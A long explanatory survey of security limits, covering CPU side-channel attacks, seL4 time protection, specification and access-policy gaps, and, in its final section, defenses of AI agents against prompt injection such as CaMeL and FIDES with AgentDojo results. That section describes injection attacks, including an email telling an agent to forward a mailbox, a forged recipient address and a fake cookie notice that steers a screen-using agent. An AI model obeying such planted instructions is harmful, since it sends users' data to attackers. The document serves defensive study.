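In May 2025, researchers in Zurich described Branch Privilege Injection. Intel's processors recorded whether a prediction came from the kernel or an ordinary program, but if the processor switched between them at the wrong moment, it could record the wrong origin. SecurityWeek reported that Intel was updating its microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, and that AMD's processors were not affected. In the same week, researchers in Amsterdam published Training Solo, in which the attacker makes the kernel's own code cause wrong predictions, so separating the kernel's predictions from the attacker's does not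 prevent the attack. VMScape, published in September, let a virtual machine read secrets from the host program that managed it.

Other leaks came from parts of the processor besides the predictor. AMD disclosed four flaws in how its processors schedule instructions, according to TweakTown's *AMD confirms it has CPU vulnerabilities akin to Meltdown and Spectre*. In April 2026, AMD disclosed another flaw in the unit that divides decimal numbers, and vuln.today's *Exposure of Sensitive Information during Transient Execution (CWE-1420)* (2026) lists it as low in severity.

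In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented an attack called interrupt injection. As MIT EECS's *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* explains, there is always a gap between wiping the predictor and using it. On AMD processors, the gap is only two instructions long. Trujillo and Yan timed an interrupt, a brief pause in which the processor does another task, to fall within the gap and leave new misleading predictions behind.

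Researchers used an interrupt injection attack to read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second on an AMD machine with all of Linux's default Spectre v2 defenses, according to The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026). In five of ten attempts, they found and read the file that holds the system's password hashes. At that rate, an attacker needs about six seconds to read a 32-byte encryption key, but about six years to read a gigabyte. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the machine. Linux now has a fix for AMD processors.

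Linux could also block interrupts during the gap, but this would probably slow it down too much. The seL4 kernel is small enough to finish its work quickly, so it already keeps interrupts off while it runs, and this particular attack would probably not work there.

Another group of attacks targets confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's data in memory to hide it even from the company that owns the machine. In autumn 2025, three projects, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, defeated such schemes from Intel and AMD with inexpensive devices attached between the processor and its memory. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which gave the attackers patterns to exploit.

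Intel and AMD replied that their schemes had never covered attackers with physical access to the memory. They had stated this exclusion, but it fits badly with the schemes' purpose, because the company that owns the machine has physical access.

### Time protection

Repairing such leaks one at a time leaves chipmakers in the defender's dilemma. seL4's developers want to rule out a whole class of them with time protection, which Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, built into an experimental version of the kernel. It separates domains, or groups of programs, in several ways:

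1. The kernel divides the larger caches between the domains.
2. It flushes, or resets, the small caches and predictors inside the processor core whenever it switches domains.
3. Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel. The copies still share a little data, which the kernel loads into the cache before every switch so that access times do not vary.
4. The kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next domain.
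5. Devices that belong to one domain cannot interrupt another.

Dividing a cache requires no special hardware if the cache is large enough. Each page of memory, typically 4 kilobytes, can go only into certain parts of the cache, and pages that share the same parts have the same "color". The kernel gives each domain pages of different colors. The number of colors is

S / (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places where a given piece of data can go, and P is the page size. The second-level cache of Ge and colleagues' Intel processor held 256 kilobytes and had eight such places, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colors. The first-level cache held 32 kilobytes, which gives only one color, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to flush it.

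Each domain needs its own copy of the kernel because even a correct kernel can carry signals between domains that share it. When two domains had separate memory but shared a kernel, a program in one could send signals to a program in the other through its choice of system calls. Different calls left different traces in the cache, which the second program could read at 395 bits per second. Separate kernels reduced the leak from 0.79 bits per signal to 0.0006.

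The fixed waiting time is needed because a flush takes longer if the previous program has changed more data. Without the wait, the duration of the reset would leak information.

Ge and colleagues measured how much information could leak from one program to another through each part of the processor. The table gives their results for the Intel machine in thousandths of a bit per signal. Sampling noise produces small readings even without a leak, so only a reading above the value in the last column is evidence of one.

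| Shared hardware | No protection | Time protection | Highest reading consistent with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cache of address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Predictor of branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Predictor based on branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

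The second-level cache still leaked. Ge and colleagues attributed this to the prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it, because switching it off cut the leak to 6.4. Dividing the cache for protection slowed most of the test programs on this machine by less than 2 percent, and the waiting time added about 0.7 percent.

Time protection does not close every channel. Two cooperating programs on different cores can signal by varying how heavily they use the connection to memory, and Ge and colleagues knew of no hardware that could divide the connection's capacity strictly enough to prevent this. They therefore required that only one domain run at a time if the aim was to stop a program from deliberately leaking secrets.

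### What commercial processors lacked

The kernel can reset only what the hardware lets it reset. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, tested three Intel processors and one Arm processor, made between 2011 and 2015. After they applied every documented reset, all four processors still had timing leaks, at least through the record of recent branches.

The Intel processors also had no instruction to flush only the first-level caches, so the kernel had to flush every cache, which could take 12 milliseconds on the oldest machine. Intel was evidently able to provide better resets, since a later microcode update closed the remaining leaks on the processors it supported, though only in combination with this slow flush.

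Ge, Yarom and Heiser proposed extending the contract between hardware and software so that the kernel can divide or reset every shared hardware feature that affects timing. The kernel would have to be able to divide any feature that several cores use at once, because a reset cannot help there. Manufacturers would also have to specify how each reset works, what kind of information it clears and how long it can take. They deliberately kept other requirements to a minimum because manufacturers don't want to reveal their designs.

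RISC-V, an open instruction set, has let researchers build hardware that meets these demands. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on a RISC-V system from ETH Zurich. A new instruction, fence.t, resets all the timing-relevant state inside a core and then waits until a fixed time. The system also has a last-level cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and flush separately.

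Flushing part of the cache separately is useful when domains share memory. Suppose one domain may send data to another but must receive no information in return. The receiver's reads change the cache, and the sender can detect the changes by timing its own access to the shared memory. If the kernel can flush just that part of the cache between the domains' turns, it can remove the trace without the delay of flushing everything.

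A hardware flush instruction also makes a proof easier, because the proof can take the instruction's effect from the contract. On older processors, the kernel could try to reset a cache by filling it with known data. According to Sison, proving that this works is infeasible without an exact model of how the cache chooses what to discard, and manufacturers would be reluctant to publish one.

The proof was unfinished in July 2026. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) had expressed time protection in a form that fits seL4's existing confidentiality proof. An important step is to show that, apart from a known shared set, the kernel touches only memory addresses that belong to the current domain. The team was still proving this for the abstract specification, and was extending *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time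 Protection* (Liang, 2025) to prove the same for the C code. The first version of the theorem will cover only domains that do not communicate. The team was also still adding the fixed waiting time to the new cache's flushes.

### The next layer down

Even a finished proof would apply only to processors that satisfy the new contract. Showing that a particular processor does so would require modeling its caches, predictors and other internal parts. Anyone can read the design of the RISC-V core because it is open source, but for most commercial processors only the manufacturer can read the design. Ge, Yarom and Heiser could not state the size of one predictor in their Intel processors because Intel had not documented it.

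Outsiders can still measure a closed processor, but sampling can never prove that no leak exists, as Ge and colleagues noted about their own data. Measurements of one model may also be a poor guide to the next. Trujillo and Yan found that one of Intel's protections stopped their attack on one generation of processors but not on another.

Hardware security also depends on the manufactured chip, which may differ from its design, and on physics. A correct processor design would not prevent Rowhammer, which depends on how charge behaves in a separate memory chip. seL4's developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to check them by other means.

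Each repair therefore moves the unproved assumption down a layer, but the new assumption can be much easier to check. Proving that a processor does not leak would require ruling out every physical effect that anyone might ever discover. An engineer with access to the core's design could try to prove that an instruction resets all the state in the core, because that design is finite.

Attacks on lower layers also tend to require more access. A flaw in a network service may be open to anyone on the internet, whereas Spectre requires some influence over what the processor runs, and the attacks on encrypted memory require physical access to the machine. Rowhammer is an exception, because an ordinary program can use it to exploit a physical flaw in memory chips. The hardware may be secure enough for a machine that runs only its owner's programs and stands in a locked room. It is less likely to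 be secure enough for a cloud server, which runs strangers' programs, usually on a processor whose design neither the server's owner nor its customers can inspect.

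## Where complexity goes when trusted code shrinks

Even on a perfect processor, a correct kernel enforces only what its specification and settings require. When designers shrink the trusted code, decisions that used to be buried in it move into specifications, access policies and configuration files, which can also be wrong. This could be called the displacement objection to the specification premise, which holds that the stated requirement captures the harm people care about.

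### Ninety decisions

Suppose a designer divides a system into ten isolated components on seL4. Each component could send messages to the nine others, so the designer has to allow or refuse each of 10 × 9 = 90 one-way channels. That gives 2⁹⁰ possible configurations, or about 10²⁷. The kernel's proof applies equally to all of them, including the one that allows every channel, so the designer can't use it to choose among them.

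If the designer gets each decision right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 90 right is only about 40 percent. In practice most of the decisions are easy, because seL4 refuses any channel that nobody has set up. If the system needs 12 channels, the designer has to justify 12 exceptions, and at the same error rate the chance of getting all 12 right is about 89 percent. A missing channel is easy to notice because something stops working, but an unnecessary one causes no trouble until an attacker uses it.

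Refusing a channel between two components doesn't always stop information from passing between them. If A may send to B and B may send to C, information from A can reach C unless B filters it. The designer therefore has to consider all the permitted channels together, which quickly gets harder as the system grows, since even twenty components have 380 possible one-way channels.

But the undivided system was no simpler in this respect. If the ten components were parts of one large process, each could read and change the data of all the others, so all 90 channels would be open. Splitting the system lets the designer close some of them, and even if the designer opens one by mistake, the system is still better isolated than the undivided one.

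### Specifications that require too little

Some of the best evidence on faulty specifications comes from distributed systems, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during a search of more than eight months in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs.

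| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A check in a sample program was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover crashed |
| Unverified code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, because protocols for keeping copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems. The comparison is loose, since the unverified systems have many more features and users.

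The 16 bugs were at the boundary between the proved code and everything else, in components that typically had only a few hundred lines. Verdi's server, for example, separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not quote these characters, so a client could insert extra commands. Bernstein had designed qmail's internal formats to avoid this kind of mistake. In another case, a function generated from proved code ran out of stack memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, just as qmail's installation instructions had left out memory limits.

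Together, two of the tool bugs would have let any program pass verification, even one that asserted something false. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made its prover crash, and the build tool reported the crash as a success.

IronFleet's specification also required less than a user might expect. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so the servers have to recognize duplicates, or they might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's code did this, but the specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because the application could remove duplicates itself, and they added a comment to make this clear. A programmer who relied on the proof without reading the specification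 closely could have misunderstood what it guaranteed.

Even an incomplete specification provides a second check on the code. A proved component misbehaves only if the code has a bug and the specification or the prover has a matching gap. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the code mishandles duplicates and a 10 percent chance that the specification leaves them out. If these errors are independent, the chance of both is 0.5 percent. They often won't be independent, though, because a team that never thought of duplicates would leave them out of both the code and the specification.

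Proofs also expose errors in specifications. Klein and colleagues report that linking seL4's abstract specification to the executable one led to about 500 changes to them, about half of which were related to bugs. A surprising number were simple typing errors in a specification that the team had already tested fairly well.

### What the manual promises

Most people who write programs for seL4 probably rely on its English reference manual rather than the abstract specification. According to Sison, there is still no proof that the specification meets the expectations the manual creates. For instance, a program can call seL4_Recv to wait for a signal. When the call returns, the programmer expects the program to have received the signal and the rest of its data to be unchanged.

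Logicians write such an expectation as a Hoare triple, which states that if one condition holds before a call, another holds after it. Researchers had verified the main loop of the Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, by assuming that the kernel satisfies certain triples, but nobody had proved that it does.

The proof is difficult because the program may have to wait for another program to send the signal, and the kernel may handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts before that happens. The proof has to show that none of them disturbs anything the waiting program relies on. Sison found no earlier kernel verification covering a call that waits for another program. In 2026 the proofs were almost complete for a few such cases. Even when they are finished, people will have to judge whether the formal triples mean the same as the English.

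### Policies longer than the kernel

Access policies can become very large. SELinux, an access control system inside Linux, denies any access that no rule allows, even to root. A typical rule lets processes of one type open and read files of another type. *Policy Description Language for Authorization using Logic-Based Programming* (2026) reports that even the simplified default policy for individual users has nearly 40,000 lines. That is more than three times the length of the seL4 kernel, although a rule is much simpler than most lines of C. Even someone who understands each line can hardly judge their combined effect.

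Android adopted SELinux in 2013. In *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution*, Im, Chen and Wallach (2018) studied 16,100 changes and found that Android's SELinux policy had grown exponentially. Isolation directly caused some of this growth. When developers split the media server, which handles sound and video, into several services with fewer privileges, the policy grew sharply, presumably because each new service needed its own rules.

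The number of rules in a policy can be a misleading measure of how much it allows. One change cut the number of rules from 1,000 to 200 but raised the number of elementary permissions from 214,000 to 2,315,000. An elementary permission lets one type of process do one thing to one type of object. The average rule granted about 200 of these before the change and more than 11,000 after it. A reader would have had to expand the rules to notice the increase.

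Manufacturers then add rules for their own devices. They sometimes have to, because a device may have hardware that standard Android lacks, such as the motion sensors in the headsets that *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025) examines. In *SEPAL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 595,236 added rules from 774 versions of manufacturers' system software. They trained a classifier on the official policy to pick out additions that looked risky or unnecessary, and it flagged 7,111 distinct rules. The flagged share of the added permissions rose from about 8 percent in Android 7 to nearly 18 percent in Android 9.

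The classifier detects departures from the official policy's usual patterns. These departures are not always dangerous, and Yu and colleagues acknowledged that judging a rule can be subjective. But some added rules clearly helped attackers. The official policy let only the storage service reach a faulty driver in devices with MediaTek chips. On several of these devices, two added rules opened another route to the driver through the process that handles the phone's radio. Yu and colleagues also used flagged rules to control a device's screen-lock password and to reach a camera without asking for permission. They reported problems to seven manufacturers, and four confirmed them.

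Despite these errors, the policy is worth having. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the official policy in Android 8 could block almost half of the kernel's bugs. An attacker who can exploit one bad rule on one phone model is still worse off than an attacker on a phone with no policy.

### Leaks that became settings

The seL4 team deliberately moved some decisions from the kernel into its configuration. While proving confidentiality, Klein and colleagues discovered many ways for information to leak through the kernel, some of which surprised even people who had worked on it for years. They changed the scheduler so that one group of programs could no longer influence when another group ran. For other leaks, they left the code alone and added conditions that the system's designer has to meet:

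- The designer must switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention.
- No group of programs may have the power to destroy something it shares with another group, because the other group could notice and so receive a signal.

The researchers wrote that, apart from the few changes to the code, the proof made seL4 "no more secure than it was to begin with". Its practical benefit was that designers could learn which settings they need. A designer who leaves a device interrupt on loses the confidentiality guarantee, even though the kernel still works as specified.

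Cloud computing raises the same problem on a larger scale, because every customer writes access rules. Even if the provider's software enforces those rules perfectly, one careless rule can let anyone on the internet read a company's private files.

### Checking policies by machine

A policy is often easier to analyze than the code it replaces. For example, Android's developers can write "neverallow" rules, which forbid a type of process from ever taking a certain action. *On the (In)Security of Non-resettable Device Identifiers in Custom Android Systems* (2025) explains that a policy that violates such a rule fails to compile, so the manufacturer finds the mistake before selling the phone. The check catches only the combinations of process type and action that someone thought to forbid.

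Amazon's Zelkova does something similar for cloud customers. It translates an access policy into a logical formula, and an automatic prover then determines whether the policy would, for instance, let strangers read stored files. The answer covers every possible request. Amazon also created Cedar, a policy language that leaves out features such as loops to make this kind of analysis easier.

On seL4, a complete list of who holds which capability is too detailed for a person to check. Klein and colleagues therefore describe a system at three levels:

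1. The policy is a graph. Each label can stand for thousands of objects, and arrows show what the programs under one label may do to the objects under another.
2. The capability description lists every object and every capability. Software tools can generate it.
3. The running system is what the initialiser, the first program to run, creates from that description.

Tools can check that the description grants nothing beyond the policy. Klein and colleagues also have a proof for the initialiser's step, but by 2014 it covered only the program's design, not its C code. In the ten-component example, the designer would have to read a graph with ten labels and arrows for 12 channels instead of a list of perhaps thousands of capabilities.

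Specifications can be tested too. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random parts of a program and checks whether the rest still passes verification. If it does, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification has a gap. The tool could rediscover IronFleet's missing requirement after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function they applied it to. But it can only find missing requirements that the code already meets, so it would have missed this one if IronFleet's developers had forgotten about duplicates altogether.

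People can also prove properties of the specification itself, as seL4's developers did for integrity and confidentiality. Each such proof rules out some bad specifications. Heiser points out that such proofs can never cover everything people expect from a system, because those expectations start out informal and a proof can cover only the ones someone has written down formally.

### Systems built for one purpose

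A designer can also avoid many policy decisions by building for a single purpose. LionsOS, which runs on seL4, is meant for devices such as payment terminals, whose job is known in advance. As Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, the designer lists the components and the channels between them in one file. A tool then generates the kernel calls that set up the system, so the designer doesn't have to handle individual capabilities.

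General-purpose systems need policies that work in many situations. Linux's scheduler, for example, has five classes with various settings, and it grew from about 11,000 lines of code in 2011 to more than 30,000. LionsOS has no universal policies. If several programs can overload the network card, the designer chooses one simple rule, such as letting them take turns, and replaces it if a later product needs something else.

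Some of these choices still affect security. Incoming network data arrives in one area of memory, which the designer can let every program read. This avoids copying the data, but it also lets programs read one another's traffic, which may not matter if the traffic is encrypted. If it does matter, the designer can add a small component that copies each packet to the right program. All the existing proofs about seL4 are compatible with both designs.

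The resulting systems are small. Heiser and colleagues compared their network drivers with Linux's drivers for the same hardware:

| Hardware | Lines in Linux | Lines in LionsOS |
|---|---|---|
| i.MX8 (Arm) | 4,775 | 569 |
| S905X3 (Arm) | 10,678 | 397 |
| Intel network card (x86) | 3,019 | 668 |

A complete payment terminal needs about 3,100 lines of trusted LionsOS code. It also uses about 66,000 lines of library code, mostly for networking and remote files, but this code cannot break the isolation between components.

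Heiser and colleagues acknowledge that some complexity has moved into the way components signal to one another. If a component signals every time it adds something to a queue, the design is simple but wastes time. If it signals only when necessary, a small mistake can leave components waiting for one another forever. They therefore modeled the components and used a model checker, a program that explores the possible orders of events, to prove that this cannot happen.

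LionsOS avoids complexity partly because it does not yet aim to support phones, laptops or cloud servers, where owners keep adding programs the designer could not have foreseen. It also lacks a finished proof of its own; Heiser expects one in 2027.

### Whether total complexity is conserved

The S905X3 driver is a counterexample to a stronger version of the displacement objection, which holds that any complexity designers remove from trusted code reappears in equal measure elsewhere. Adding the driver's queue code, the two components that share the network card among programs, and the copying component brings the total from 397 lines to 898, still less than a tenth of the Linux driver alone. The Linux driver probably has features that LionsOS lacks, but leaving them out creates no work elsewhere if a device doesn't need them.

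Earlier examples also contradict the strong claim. The web server ran about as well on a tailored Linux kernel as on the full one, and qmail left its file checks to the operating system, which already performed them.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that some complexity remains however small the trusted code becomes. Splitting Android's media server into separate services required more rules, and seL4's designers have to meet conditions that the kernel does not enforce. Someone must also decide what each component may do, whether it is a network driver or an AI agent. If a system with ten components needs 12 channels, no policy language can eliminate them. Tools can check that the system has exactly those 12, but only someone who knows what the system is for can tell whether one of them should be closed.

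## Restricting what an AI's outputs may do so that they can be approved

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as programs that send email or pay bills. A designer can restrict the model's outputs and check each one before it takes effect, instead of trusting the model. The allowed outputs determine how much the check can establish.

### Approval with a guarantee

Bounded approval is a finite check of an output whose success guarantees that a stated harm stays within a stated limit. Let h(y, s) be the harm that output y can do when the world is in state s, and let L be the limit. The check must always finish, and it must satisfy

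check accepts y ⇒ h(y, s) ≤ L, for every state s that can arise

Suppose a shop lets an AI assistant grant refunds by naming an order and an amount. A program checks that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it before and that the amount is at most $20. If the check succeeds, the shop loses at most $20 on that order, whatever the AI's reasons were.

Suppose the assistant writes a letter to a customer, and a manager reads it and finds nothing wrong. The letter may still contain a promise the manager overlooked, so this is inspection rather than bounded approval.

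Limiting each output does not limit their combined effect. A thousand refunds of $20 cost $20,000, so a shop that wants to limit its total losses also needs a daily cap on refunds. Even an AI that can only choose among eight options can produce 8¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 choices. A reviewer must examine all of these sequences unless each option is acceptable whatever came before it, or a cap on the running total limits the combined harm.

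### From eight options to free text

The table orders outputs roughly by how much freedom they give the AI.

| Output | Possible outputs | What the reviewer must check | Does the check end in a guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight options | 8 (3 bits) | Every option, before the AI runs | Yes |
| A refund from $0 to $20, in cents | 2,001 (about 11 bits) | The largest refund | Yes |
| Typed data, such as an email address | Too many to list | The format, then the value against a list or rule | Only if such a list or rule exists |
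| A tool call with limited rights | Depends on the tool | The tool, every argument and any running total | Yes, if the tool works as described |
| A program with a proof | No fixed limit | The statement that the proof establishes | Yes, for what the statement covers |
| 500 characters of free text | About 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ | What any reader might do because of it | No |

A reviewer needs to check only the largest refund because the harm grows with the amount. A room number has no worst value, so the reviewer would have to consider every room. If the output is typed data, a program can quickly confirm that it has the form of an email address, but not that the address is Bob's. If the output is a program with a proof, a proof checker does most of the checking, as with proof-carrying code.

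At one byte per character, 500 characters hold 4,000 bits. A person can read that much text in a minute, but a guarantee that it is safe would have to cover everything a reader or another AI might do in response.

Counting the bits in an output helps measure how much one model can influence another. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of output this way, with a yes-or-no answer lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. The number of bits does not measure harm, because a single bit can open a floodgate and a long program with a suitable proof may be safe to run.

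In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let one model pass another only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a vetted list. In their shopping agent, an isolated model reads each product review and returns two whole numbers, one of which scores the review's support for the product from 0 to 10. A dishonest reviewer can cause a false score but cannot pass on an instruction. The numbers need limits, though, because a large enough number can encode any text. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for a similar reason.

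### Keeping an attacker's text away from the plan

Most of these designs address prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that a third party has put in text it reads. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward all the user's messages to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to follow the instructions in the request while ignoring those in the email.

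*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. The paper describes six designs that give an attacker different amounts of influence.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless the text is in the request itself |
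| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any data | The details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Two models | One model plans, and another reads the data but has no tools | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which may call reading models | The values that the program handles |
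| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The choice of action, but not the wording of the reply |

The map-reduce design resembles Bernstein's isolated picture decoder. If a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, a hostile file can at worst be misclassified as an invoice.

Restricting an AI to a fixed list of actions offers less protection if the actions are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injected instruction could still make the assistant find private files and move them to a public folder.

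### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known design in which the planner writes a program. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

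1. The planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that gets the last email, asks for Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email, which the policy always allows, and records that the contents came from an untrusted source.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter records that this address came from the untrusted email.
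4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose an attacker wrote the last email. An instruction to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything. A false address for Bob is more dangerous, because it has the right form and the program does send a message to it. Willison's earlier design, which used two models but did not track where values came from, would have sent the reminder to the attacker, whereas CaMeL stops at the policy check.

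CaMeL labels each value with "capabilities", which show where the data came from and who may read it. These differ from seL4's capabilities, which are tokens that let a program act.

### CaMeL's results with and without its policies

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, with attacks hidden in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes a 67 percent completion rate for CaMeL. Other researchers later measured lower rates.

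In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks three times with each of two models. The table combines the results for both models and counts only the attack runs that finished.

| CaMeL on banking tasks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Policies off | 66 of 96 (69%) | 5 of 622 |
| Policies on | 36 of 96 (38%) | 0 of 588 |

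Separating the planner from the data evidently stopped most of these attacks. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needs an action that the plan for that task would never contain. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks, but they also cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. Both models completed 18 of 48 tasks with the policies on, which suggests that the limit was the policies and not the models' ability.

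An agent with no defense completes more tasks, but more attacks on it succeed. In Costa and colleagues' tests with an older model, an undefended agent completed 99 percent of the banking tasks, and 48 attacks succeeded.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL on all four environments. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The SecureClaw system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. CaMeL's lower completion rate may be partly due to the adaptation, since the two systems connect to the benchmark differently.

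A score of zero successful attacks is weak evidence on its own. In *The Same Zero* (2026), a filter that removes tools the task doesn't seem to need also reduced successful attacks to zero, though the agent then completed only 25 percent of its tasks. The filter relies on a model's judgment, so a better attack might get past it. The argument for CaMeL at least covers attacks nobody has tried, provided that the interpreter and the policies are correct.

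### FIDES and answers of one bit

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before the system reads the data, which makes it hard to handle tasks whose next step depends on the data's contents. Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, calls its planner again after every step but hides untrusted data from it.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores them under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planner only the name, so the planner can pass the data on without seeing them.

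Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. The planner has an isolated model read the emails and return only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants, and a tool enters them in the calendar without exposing them to the planner. Only one bit of information from the emails has therefore affected the planner's choice of action. An attacker can still get a false meeting added to the calendar, but can't make the planner do anything else.

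Two rules apply before each action. An action with serious consequences needs a trusted origin, and a message may go only to people allowed to read everything in it. Costa and colleagues tested these rules on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They checked the successful attacks by hand and removed those the benchmark had misjudged. The last column averages the four environments.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
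|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary, with the rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with the rules | 0 | 50% |

Hiding the data therefore restored some of the performance lost to the rules. Switching to a stronger planner, OpenAI's o1 model, helped further, raising the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41 to 68 percent.

The zeros are partly a result of how Costa and colleagues labeled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every attack in advance. A company writing its own labels doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. The test also left out the restricted answers because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the figures provide little evidence of how well one-bit answers work in practice.

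### Why usefulness falls

Some tasks conflict with the rules. About 44 percent of the banking tasks require the planner to see data before choosing its next action, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks. One banking task is to read a file and follow the instructions in it. No rule based on where data came from can allow that task and also stop an attacker who has replaced the file.

Long tasks are harder still. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that software engineers keep looking at results and changing their approach, which an agent can't do if it has to plan everything first. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defenses on AgentDojo and on a new set of tasks that require more of these changes. Every defended GPT-4o agent completed far fewer of the new tasks than the undefended one.

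An agent that operates a computer through its screen is an extreme case. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner write a complete program, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen, before the system read the screen. The average program had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran.

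The system kept up to 57 percent of the undefended agent's performance, but this figure allows five attempts per task and counts the task as done if any succeeds. On the first attempt it was 28 percent. In real use, somebody would have to recognize the successful attempt, and the failed ones might already have changed something.

The guarantee was also weaker. A policy can restrict an action called "send email", but a click at a given point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file, so Foerster and colleagues left such policies out. They then placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices. The attack steered the agent down a branch that the planner had already written, without adding any new action.

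Several systems from 2026 lose less usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) describes one that holds back suspicious effects while the agent continues working. It completed 84.6 percent of the tasks in one test, against 87.0 percent for the undefended agent. Tasks that continued after one held effect kept 90 percent of their usefulness, but those with two or more kept only 62 percent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange messages. Protecting each agent separately added a lot of overhead, but also protecting the messages usually added little more.

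### What users still have to trust

For the actions these designs control, the TCB no longer includes the model that reads hostile data, but it still includes the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could fail to track untrusted data. For instance, if a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted.

They wrote their own interpreter in Lean and proved that labeled data can influence only the results it is allowed to, except where a program explicitly states an exception. Their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with its best models. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing a file that the user had told the agent to obey.

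The tools must also do what their descriptions say, and someone has to write the policies. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. A rule can also easily miss something. The policy in *The Same Zero* checked a message's recipient by looking for fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", so it missed the fields in AgentDojo's email tool, which are called "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

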